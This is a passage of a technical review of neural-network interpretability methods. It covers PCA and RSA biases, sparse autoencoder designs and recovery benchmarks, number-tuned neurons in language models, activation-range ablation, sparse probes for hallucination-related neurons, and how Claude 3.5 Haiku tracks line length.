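In a plot of the first two principal components, the strings formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. Lampinen and colleagues then removed all the other components and let the network finish its computation. It still got the easy feature right every time, but its answers for the hard feature were no better than guessing unless the researchers kept at least four components. Training on additional easy features pushed the hard one into later components. Someone who looked only at the first few components would conclude that the network only copied some of its inputs.

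Ranking single units has a similar problem. Most units responded to the easy feature, which usually explained more of a unit's activity even when the unit also had information about the hard feature. If a researcher labeled each unit with the feature that best explained it, few units would get the hard feature's label. A linear probe would find both features, since the network's own outputs are linear readouts of this layer. But the researcher would first have to think to test whether those four inputs add up to an odd number.

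PCA has also done poorly on language models. Barez and colleagues report that in a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and others, it was worse than most alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and steering a model's output. They add that PCA beats sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating a feature, so high-variance directions can still be useful candidates.

Variance can mislead comparisons between networks as well. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a common way to compare two networks, or a network and a brain, without matching up their units. The researcher measures the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two sets of distances. Suppose that two features can each be present or absent, which makes four inputs. Network P has nine identical units for the easy feature and one for the hard feature,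 Q has one for the easy and nine for the hard, and R has a single unit for the easy feature. The squared distances are:

| Inputs differ in | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature only | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard feature only | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Across the six pairs, two of each kind, P's distances correlate at 0.99 with R's but at −0.32 with Q's, even though P and Q represent the same two features and R represents only one of them.

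Trained networks behaved much like this example. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other, presumably because they computed it in different ways.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes a more general version of the problem, in which two networks with the same underlying axes but different numbers of copies of each can have arbitrarily different similarity matrices. It proposes removing the repetition before comparing the networks. The distortion may often be moderate in practice, since in a comparison of many models cited in the paper, RSA scores correlated at 0.73 with scores from ridge regression, which predicts one system's responses from the other's.

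In neuroscience, researchers often estimate the "noise ceiling", the best score they think a model of the brain could achieve, from how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues worry that if two people compute the same hard feature in different ways, neither brain will predict that part of the other's activity, and a model without the feature could still reach the ceiling. In one of their comparisons, networks trained on hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on several easy features. Researchers don't know whether brains have the same bias, since brains learn by different rules and have to save energy.

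### What each autoencoder design assumes

Sparse autoencoders don't rank directions by variance, but their design also restricts which features they can isolate. Hindupur and colleagues explain the restriction by treating the encoder as a projection, which replaces the linear readout v with the nearest code in a set S of allowed codes:

z = the code π in S that minimizes ‖π − v‖²

If v is (0.9, 0.5, −1), a ReLU autoencoder returns (0.9, 0.5, 0), because it allows any code without negative values. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 also requires all but one value to be zero, so it returns (0.9, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones, which determines which entries are active. With a threshold of 0.6, it also returns (0.9, 0, 0). Training can therefore find only the sparse codes that the encoder can produce, which may not include the best one.

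The same paper introduces SpaDE, a design in which each dictionary entry has a prototype, a learned point in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the input to every prototype, scales these distances, and projects their negatives onto the set of codes whose values are nonnegative and sum to 1. For example, scaled distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 give the code (0.7, 0.3, 0). Each entry is therefore active in a limited region around its prototype, and the number of active entries can vary between inputs.

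| Design | Allowed codes | One entry can isolate a concept if | Active entries per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative values | a flat boundary separates it from the rest | Variable |
| JumpReLU | Zero, or above a threshold | a flat boundary separates it from the rest | Variable |
| TopK | No negative values, at most k above zero | it lies at a different angle from the rest | At most k, the same limit for all |
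| SpaDE | No negative values, adding up to 1 | it lies at a distance from the rest | Variable |

To test these assumptions, Hindupur and colleagues made clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. A flat boundary could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those close to it. They scored each entry by its F1, which combines precision (the share of active cases that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's cases in which the entry is active):

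F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 for one that it couldn't. An entry scores 0.5 if, for instance, it covers the target cluster and two others of the same size, because its recall is then 1 and its precision is 1/3. TopK did rather poorly on both clusters, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

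Several entries together can sometimes isolate a concept that no single entry can. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when this is possible for ReLU autoencoders. A single entry can isolate a concept only if the smallest convex region around the concept doesn't touch the smallest convex region around all the other points. For a group of entries that must all be active, the concept's region only has to exclude those other points.

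The difference matters for bell-shaped tuning. Among the values 1 to 5, no single ReLU entry can be active only at 3, because 3 lies between other values. But if one entry is active above 2.5 and another is active below 3.5, then 3 is the only value at which both are active. Each has a monotonic tuning curve, so a researcher who examined them separately would find no detector for 3. The theorem shows that suitable entries can exist, but training may not find them.

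Hindupur and colleagues also tested concepts that need different numbers of dimensions. In a 128-dimensional space, they placed five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of entries for every cluster, and its error for a cluster fell below 20 percent of the variance only when k exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more entries for clusters with more dimensions and kept the error below 20 percent for nearly all of them.

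Results on trained models were similar but less clear. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for entries that matched parts of speech. SpaDE's best entries had an F1 of 1, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower and peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. On DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had the best entries for all ten image classes. But people supplied the part-of-speech and image-class labels, and the models may divide their inputs differently. Most of these tests also contained non-overlapping clusters, which suit SpaDE. The researchers recommend SpaDE only as an example of matching a design to the data.

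### How many known features autoencoders recover

Several tests from 2026 measure recovery on artificial activations that satisfy the basic assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that features are directions whose contributions add up. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations of 100 numbers by adding an average of 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions. They gave every autoencoder the right dictionary size and the right average number of active entries.

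When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them. Three other designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features. One of them, BatchTopK, had entries with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three features, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers then varied the frequencies, as in real data, so that the most common features could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but even TopK recovered fewer than half of the features.

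Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is another example of the variance bias. A feature that is 20,000 times rarer adds about 20,000 times less variance, so ignoring it adds little to an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder also has few examples of rare features to learn from.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. Some of its 16,384 features are correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature, like "golden retriever", can be active only when a broader one, like "dog", is active. The autoencoders had only 4,096 entries, because a real model probably has more features than any dictionary has entries. The best design was Matryoshka, which trains each of several nested parts of its dictionary to rebuild the activations by itself. Its entries detected their best-matching features with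 an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the right labels had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so those features could be read almost completely from the activations.

Matryoshka achieved this despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which picks entries one at a time to fit whatever remains unexplained, reconstructed best, but its entries matched the true features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well, evidently because it fit the data using accidental overlaps between them.

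Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, also found very low recovery in 200 fits of the original ReLU design on 256 features. None recovered the full set, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. Doubling the training time made no real difference in the setting tested. However, the codes were hardly sparse, averaging 75 to 123 active entries for activations of only 64 numbers. With that many active entries, very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data. Strengthening the penalty did not always help, since the strongest one tested gave denser codes and a worse match than the next strongest.

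| Test | Known features | Dimensions | Dictionary entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 3,200 | TopK recovers 99.9%, three others almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, varied frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 3,200 | TopK recovers 43%, three others 7–9% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 4,096 | Best average F1 about 0.88 |
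| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 256 or 512 | 0–3.6% with a cosine of at least 0.95 |

The results are not directly comparable. The F1 of 0.88 is an average over entries, and 4,096 entries could match at most a quarter of the features one to one. Requiring a cosine of 0.95 is also much stricter than requiring 0.8.

Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they rely on for real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked several scores from a standard benchmark against the truth on artificial data, and tracked them while autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Two scores, which measure how removing dictionary entries affects probes, were unreliable. In versions that removed 500 entries, both fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. In versions that removed many entries, one of them also tended to give lower ranks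 to autoencoders that were closer to the truth. The most reliable score measured how well a few entries could predict labels across 113 data sets.

### How far the results apply to large models

Unlike artificial features, the features of a large language model may not be straight directions, and they occur together in more complicated ways than a simple hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge these differences and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. They still regard their benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails when its central assumption holds exactly is unlikely to work on a real model.

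This result is good evidence against blaming the failures of autoencoders entirely on features that aren't straight directions, but it doesn't prove that real models are harder in every way. By the benchmark's own calculations, its features overlap more than trillions of random directions would in a modern language model, which has many more dimensions. The features in the 100-dimensional test overlap even more. An autoencoder might fail on the artificial data because of crowding that is less severe in a large model.

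Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed random or close to random. In their main comparison, the restricted versions scored about the same as the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting concepts from single entries (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that these scores can't show that an autoencoder has found real features.

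The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison makes the restricted versions look more random than they were. The version that did best on editing had to keep each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fixed random directions, the editing score was only about 0.55. Overall, the ordinary autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing.

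Artificial experiments can refute a general rule even if their features are unrealistic. One network that relies on a feature that accounts for only 5 percent of the variance is enough to show that such a small share doesn't make a feature unimportant. An autoencoder that explains 71 percent of the variance but misses most of the features shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovering the features. Only evidence from large models can show how often either happens in them.

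In a 2024 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Dan Braun and others trained one autoencoder to rebuild a language model's activations and another to preserve the model's output and later activations. The first had 593 entries clustered around a single high-variance direction, while the second had only two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the output, so most of those 593 entries described variation that the model hardly used.

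Other evidence suggests that variance can be a better guide to which features matter in ordinary networks than in these experiments. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Thomas Fel and others of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and matter more for the networks' decisions, although complex ones still contributed. If simple features also explain more variance in those networks, a search by variance would find many of the features that matter most. In their own experiments, Lampinen and colleagues removed that advantage by giving the easy and hard features equal roles.

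## Number tuning and activation ranges in language-model neurons

In a study of number in language models, Wu and colleagues ranked the same neurons by two criteria and compared the results. They used 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the activations of MLP neurons at the position of n in "The number is n", for every n from 1 to 40.

### Two rankings of the same neurons

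Wu and colleagues first ranked neurons by the linear correlation between activation and number, using some of the numbers, and then tested each model's top neuron on the rest. The correlations on the held-out numbers ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across models, so every model had at least one neuron that followed number fairly closely. None of the top-ranked neurons in any model had a bell-shaped tuning curve.

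For the second ranking, they split the numbers into even and odd, fitted a quadratic curve to one half, measured R² on the other, and kept the 30 neurons with the highest scores. They counted a neuron as bell-shaped if, over all 40 numbers, the quadratic beat a straight line by more than 0.15 in R² and peaked between 5 and 36. Between 0 and 43 percent of the top 30 met this definition.

They also presented each number as a word, because a neuron might respond to particular digits instead of the number those digits stand for. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the digit and word tuning curves, averaged over all well-tuned bell-shaped neurons in each model.

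| Family | Parameters (billions) | Bell-shaped among the top 30 | Digit–word correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 17%, 20%, 23%, 43% | 0.64, 0.64, 0.65, 0.69 |
| Phi | 3.8, 14 | 13%, 27% | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Mistral | 8, 24 | 17%, 40% | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Gemma | 9, 27 | 23%, 0% | 0.69, 0.51 |
| Qwen | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32, 72 | 10%, 3%, then 0% in the other five | 0.55, 0.45, 0.46, 0.38, 0.01, 0.36, 0.64 |

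Among all well-tuned neurons, Wu and colleagues report hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped ones, with some in every model, including models with a zero in the table. The table can show zero for these models because a quadratic also fits a straight line, so monotonic neurons can fill all 30 places.

The differences between families are also not clear-cut. The two Gemma models differ from each other by seven neurons out of 30, about as much as Llama and Qwen do at 8 billion parameters. Instruction tuning alone does not explain the differences either. The Qwen models were not instruction-tuned, but neither was the larger Phi model, where eight of the top 30 neurons were bell-shaped.

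In Llama, Phi and Mistral, the digit–word correlations exceeded those of random neurons, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.51. Many bell-shaped neurons in these families therefore keep much of their tuning when "17" is written as "seventeen", although the margin over random neurons was modest in the smaller Mistral model. Most Qwen neurons kept less of their tuning. The correlation doesn't depend on the height of the curves, so a neuron could respond much more weakly to words and still have a high correlation. Wu and colleagues only recorded these neurons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models use them.

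### What each ranking leaves out

A linear ranking is certain to exclude bell-shaped neurons only when the top correlations are very high. Wu and colleagues say it returns none "by construction", for any positive cutoff on the quadratic's advantage. But R² can't exceed 1, so a quadratic can beat a straight line by more than 0.15 only if the line's R² is below 0.85, which means a correlation below 0.92. If a model's top neurons all exceed 0.92, none of them can pass a cutoff of 0.15. In at least one model, however, the best neuron had a held-out correlation of only 0.68, an R² of 0.46, so a quadratic could beat the line by much more than 0.15.

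A neuron whose response was a parabola peaking at 30 would have a linear correlation of 0.88 over the numbers 1 to 40, higher than the best neuron in some of these models. It would also count as bell-shaped, because adding a quadratic term raises its R² from 0.77 to 1. The absence of such neurons from the top of the linear ranking therefore partly reflects the models themselves, not just the score. The main conclusion still holds, because changing the score did change which shapes ranked highest.

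The quadratic ranking is also biased, because it can count a monotonic neuron as bell-shaped. For example, if a neuron's response rises steadily as the number increases from 1 to 15 and then stays flat, a straight line fits it with an R² of 0.64 and a quadratic with an R² of 0.95. The quadratic's fitted peak is at 28, so the neuron meets the definition of bell-shaped even though its response never falls. Some of the neurons in the table may be of this kind, but not all of them are, because Wu and colleagues plot a neuron from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a real peak near 18. Checking on held-out data whether the response falls on both sides of the peak would separate the two cases.

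The quadratic ranking misses both the multi-peaked neurons that matter for arithmetic and neurons with narrow peaks, although Wu and colleagues call it shape-agnostic. For example, a neuron that responds only to 20 gets an R² of 0.03.

### The tests in animal studies

Wu and colleagues also write that ranking by linear correlation recovers the findings of biological studies of number neurons. But the linear ranking did not return bell-shaped tuning, the best-known of those findings, which researchers had found with ANOVA. Roitman and colleagues, who call ANOVA "model-free", added linear regression because they expected monotonic responses.

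ANOVA is still used. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* uses it to test each neuron for effects of number (1 to 5) and format (dots or signs). In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, ANOVA selected 191 of 467 neurons. All 191 had roughly monotonic responses, and 81 percent of them rose with number. *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes both peaked and monotonic responses in one monkey brain area. For example, one neuron peaked at two and another rose all the way to four.

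*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, which studies artificial networks, is a closer precedent for the linear ranking. It selects units with a large regression coefficient for the number of objects in an image and a small one for their total area. It reports 23 monotonic units before training and 62 after. As in the language models, a linear score favored finding monotonic units.

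After ANOVA, researchers usually average the curves of neurons with the same preferred number, which can produce the opposite error. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, simulated 100 noisy neurons whose responses only rose or only fell from 1 to 5. Half would have preferred 1 and half 5 without noise, but the noise made some respond most to 2, 3 or 4 by chance, so the averaged curves had peaks at those numbers.

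Chen and Verguts propose this as an explanation for the bell-shaped tuning curves that Viswanathan and Nieder reported. This possibility makes the averaged curves alone weak evidence of number tuning. The explanation is less convincing for Nieder and Merten's neurons, because their preferred numbers agreed well between two halves of the trials and their curves were narrow. Plotting the curves from held-out trials would remove the artifact.

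### Linear or logarithmic spacing

Researchers also disagree about how language models space numbers. On a linear scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 110 is from 120. On a logarithmic scale, pairs of numbers with the same ratio are equally far apart, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) had six models repeat numbers from groups around successive powers of ten. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to project the activations onto the first principal component, then measured how fast the gaps between groups grew. A growth factor of 1 means logarithmic spacing, and a factor of 10 means linear spacing. PCA gave factors from 0.54 to 1.33. They also used partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction that varies most closely with a known quantity, here the number itself. PLS gave a higher factor in every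 model, from 1.15 to about 15.

AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that PLS distorts the spacing to fit its target, while PCA preserves it. They are probably right about PLS, because the largest numbers dominate a target made of raw values. But PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which could reflect the number of digits, since the groups differ in that too. A direction that encoded only the number of digits would space the groups equally and give a factor of 1.

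Their control experiment supports this concern. When they used random letter strings of matching lengths, the first component in two of the models still ordered the strings well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and factors of 0.53 and 0.60. But the component explained only about half as much variance as it did with numbers, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of numbers in addition questions. The numbers had two to ten digits, and the predictions correlated strongly with the true values. "Linearly" means that a weighted sum of activations gives the logarithm, so the title is consistent with logarithmic spacing. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, also trained probes on logarithms. In one model,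 the median error was about 2.3 percent of the number's value on artificial prompts and 19 percent on scientific papers.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, proposes that both sides are right because the spacing between number representations is logarithmic over the whole range but nearly linear over short stretches, where a linear probe can succeed. Cacioli measured the distances between the representations of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama and Mistral models. At the best Llama layers, differences in logarithm explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 percent for ordinary differences. The logarithmic model fitted better than the linear one at every layer in the second half of both networks.

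The measurements are good evidence for compressed spacing, but the earlier results conflicted less than the proposal assumes. Cacioli describes Zhu and colleagues' probes as favoring a linear target, but Zhu and colleagues had trained those probes on logarithms. The actual conflict was between PCA and a PLS direction fitted to raw numbers. The point about short ranges still matters for single neurons. Over the numbers 1 to 40, an exactly logarithmic response has a linear correlation of 0.91 with the number, so a neuron can score high in a linear ranking without having a linear response.

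Wu and colleagues offer a reason why training might produce compressed spacing. Suppose a model places each number n at a point φ(n) on a line of fixed length and reads the position with constant noise. Common numbers then deserve more room, because the model has to tell them apart more often. If p(n) is the frequency of n, the best arrangement satisfies

φ′(n) ∝ p(n)

where φ′(n) is the space around n. If frequency falls as 1/n, φ(n) is proportional to log n. The best position on the line always rises with n, but single neurons that contribute to that position can still be bell-shaped.

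Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that frequency falls roughly as n to the power −0.77. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, φ(n) would then grow roughly as n to the power 0.23, which is less compressed than a logarithm. The fitted power for the models' distances was about 0.01, which is almost exactly logarithmic. Word frequency may therefore explain why the models' distances are compressed, but not the full amount of compression. Part of the gap could come from measuring distances across thousands of dimensions instead of positions on a line, because distances in a monotonic population grow as a square root, which looks like extra compression.

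None of these measurements shows that a model computes with the logarithm. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of a Mistral model along the probe's direction for the answer, and the model gave a larger sum in 73 percent of cases. For the numbers being added, however, the model apparently used the individual digits, although probes could decode the value of the whole number so far at each digit's position. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the activation at the 7 in 5678 + 1234 with one from 9999, the answer rose from 6912 to 6932, as if only that digit had changed.

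Cacioli found a similar gap between how strong a pattern is and how much the model uses it. At an early layer, shifting Llama's activations along a magnitude direction affected its comparisons about four times as much as a random shift did, but the ratio was only 1.2 at the layer with the clearest logarithmic pattern. The probe that supplied this direction used 4,096 weights to fit 26 numbers and fitted perfectly at every layer, so other directions that fit equally well might have given different results.

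A model can also answer incorrectly when a probe can read the correct answer from its activations. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation. The models answered correctly 50 to 70 percent of the time, while linear probes on their activations were correct over 90 percent of the time.

### Activation ranges and the strongest examples

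Researchers often label a neuron by reading only the inputs that activate it most. Suppose a neuron's activation equals the number in the prompt, from 1 to 40. Its five strongest examples are 36 to 40, so a reader might call it a detector for numbers in the high thirties. A second neuron, with a bell-shaped response that peaks at 20, has its strongest examples from 18 to 22 and looks like the same kind of detector. The top examples don't show that the first response is monotonic and the second is bell-shaped. They also don't show that a half-strength activation means a number near 20 for the first neuron but either of two numbers, one on each side of 20, for the second.

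In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) also examined weaker activations. Their "neurons" are entries of the hidden state that one layer passes to the next, not MLP neurons. In a Llama model given news stories, they associated one unit mainly with science and technology. Stories near its average activation were about microprocessors. Stories with the highest activations had a business angle, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Those with the lowest included one about a gene that produced marathon runners. Someone who read only the top stories might have labeled the unit "technology companies". The example is only an illustration, since it has just three stories at each level.

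Their main experiment tested whether they could remove one category from a model without harming the others. For each unit, they calculated the average μ and standard deviation σ of its activation on texts in the target category. They then set the unit to zero only when its activation fell within

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

and compared this with setting it to zero on every input. They did this in the next-to-last layer, for the 30 percent of units with the highest activations in Llama and the top 50 percent in GPT-2 and BERT. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

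| Model and task | Target, always zero | Target, zero in range | Others, always zero | Others, zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| BERT, news | 27.1 | 26.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 |

Using ranges removed the target category almost as well and did less damage to other categories, except in BERT, where neither method harmed them. It also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with ranges and to between 11.6 and 12.8 without them.

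Haider and colleagues conclude that different concepts occupy distinct ranges with limited overlap, but the Llama results suggest considerable overlap, since the other categories still lost 48 and 66 points. The ranges are also very wide. If two categories have bell-shaped activation distributions with the same spread, and their averages are two standard deviations apart, the range for one still contains 69 percent of the other's activations. The averages have to be 2.5 standard deviations apart for the range to exclude half of them. Some of the benefit may come from changing fewer activations. A comparison with the same number of random changes could test this.

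Their count of polysemantic units, which encode several concepts, also depends on the selection criterion. They classify a unit as polysemantic if it ranks among the most active for more than one category. In GPT-2, the top 30 percent of units for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 percent. A unit that is highly active on all text would appear in both groups even if it carried no information about sentiment.

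### Choosing among correlated neurons

A sparse probe avoids that problem because a unit with the same activation on every input doesn't help it predict anything. But when many neurons carry similar information, which ones the probe selects can be close to arbitrary.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested an earlier claim that a few "H-neurons" detect and influence hallucination (false or unsupported statements). They asked Google's Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then used the contributions of 348,160 MLP neurons to train a probe, with an L1 penalty, to tell the two groups apart. On three sets of questions, the probe gave nonzero weights to between four and ten neurons.

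On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe's detection score was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches. But 19 of the 22 neurons it selected across the three sets correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron it had left out.

The L1 penalty makes the probe's choice between near-copies unstable because it doesn't favor an even split. If the probe needs a total weight of 2 from two near-copies, the splits 2 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2 all have the same L1 penalty, so small accidents of the training data determine which split it learns. The L2 penalties for these splits are 4, 2 and 4, so an L2 penalty favors the even split.

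Splitting weight evenly among similar neurons can push the whole group down the ranking. If ten near-copies share a weight of 2, each gets 0.2 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.5. This would explain why Cavus and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons selected by probes trained with L1 and L2 penalties. When they took the same number of top-ranked neurons from the L2 probe, these included only 0 to 25 percent of the neurons chosen with L1.

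They also retrained the L1 probe on random resamples of the data and compared the selected sets by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. For two sets of eight neurons, 0.45 means that about five appear in both. That is far more than chance would give among 348,160 neurons, so the selection is not random. The probe selects from the same groups and often picks the same neurons, but any individual neuron may not be selected again when the data are resampled.

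Results across question sets are consistent with this. The trivia and biomedical probes shared four neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. Yet the trivia probe scored 0.87 on biomedical questions, so probes can transfer even when their neurons mostly differ.

The evidence that these neurons control hallucination is weaker. Setting the nine neurons from a trivia run to zero lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, a statistically significant change, but zeroing random neurons from the same layers also lowered it, to 48.2 percent. Doubling the nine neurons' activations lowered accuracy slightly too, to 49.0 percent. If the neurons controlled hallucination, increasing and decreasing their activations should have opposite effects.

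Fitting a sparse probe for number would involve the same choice among monotonic neurons. Any two neurons that each have a correlation of 0.9 with number must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other, and usually more. Listing each selected neuron with its close substitutes would describe the result more accurately than listing the selected neurons alone.

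## Sparse autoencoders and continuous quantities

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a quantity first. But its dictionary can have millions of features, so they still need a score to pick out the ones that track a given quantity. For continuous quantities, several recent studies use between-value variance. They average a feature's activation at each of the k values of the quantity and compute

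between-value variance = Σ(mᵥ − m)² / k

where mᵥ is the average at value v and m is the mean of those averages. Like ANOVA, this score can pick up a peak anywhere in the range, but it ignores noise and favors strong, wide tuning curves. A feature with an activation of 1 over a third of the values and 0 elsewhere has a variance of 0.22. If it is active over only a thirtieth of them, the variance is 0.03.

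### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

Code, emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in such text. To place a break correctly, the model needs the number of characters so far in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its input doesn't state the line width or how many characters each token has. In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, the word is too long to fit, so the model predicts a line break.

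For systematic tests, the researchers removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They analyzed the activations with a ten-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one dictionary for several layers. Of two features active at the end of the 42-character line, one seemed to respond to character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers averaged every feature's activation at each count and looked for smooth curves with large variance across counts.

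They found ten such features. Each is active over a limited range of counts, much as a place cell is active over part of a track, and the ranges widen as the count rises. For most counts, two features are active.

A linear probe could read the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activations at each of the 150 counts and applied PCA. They needed six components to account for 95 percent of the variance, and in the first three, the averages follow a twisting curve that resembles a helix. A linear probe can succeed on a helix by reading the position along its axis, without detecting that the activations also turn around that axis. A researcher who used only the probe might therefore conclude that the model represents the count along a straight line.

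The ten features and the curve describe the same activity. Suppose two neighboring features have perpendicular directions of length 1. As the count rises, θ goes from 0° to 90°, the strength of one feature falls as cos θ, and the strength of the other rises as sin θ. Their vector sum always has length 1, so the path is an arc, and both strengths are about 0.71 halfway. If the strengths changed linearly instead, both would be 0.5 halfway and the path would be a straight line. The averages of activations rebuilt from the ten features alone followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

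The curve also explains why a probe for a single count can have more than one peak. Each of 150 probes, one trained for each count, responded most near its own count. Its response fell below zero at some distance and then rose again, giving a faint second peak on each side. Such peaks appear whenever many values have to fit into a few dimensions, because the directions for distant values can't all be perpendicular. Someone searching for multi-peaked tuning could therefore mistake a weak second peak for a sign that a unit has a second preferred value.

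### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the line width mainly at the line-break tokens, so it has to combine information from different positions. It does this with attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. For each earlier token, a head computes a score by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry, one from the current token and one from the earlier token, and adding up the products. The higher the score, the more the head copies from that earlier token.

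Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads", which give a line-break token a high score when the current count is slightly below the width of the line that the token ended. A two-dimensional version shows how this works. Place a count i at angle ωi on a circle and a width w at angle ωw. If the head rotates the count by ωε, the score is

score = cos(ω(w − i − ε))

On a large enough circle, this is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. If the model represented count and width on straight lines, the head could only multiply them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, while a count of 100 and a width of 150 would give 15,000, even though the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 50.

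A single boundary head can't distinguish all the distances from the end of the line. One head, for example, has similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain, like points on opposite slopes of a bell curve. Three heads in the same layer peak at different distances, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances in the relevant range.

Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. A boundary derived from the average activations identified line breaks in real text with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

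The researchers tested the account by intervening on the model. Ablating the count's main components in an early layer made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. To change the count itself, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

new activation = a − μ(true count) + μ(c)

Making this change within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a break before "aluminum".

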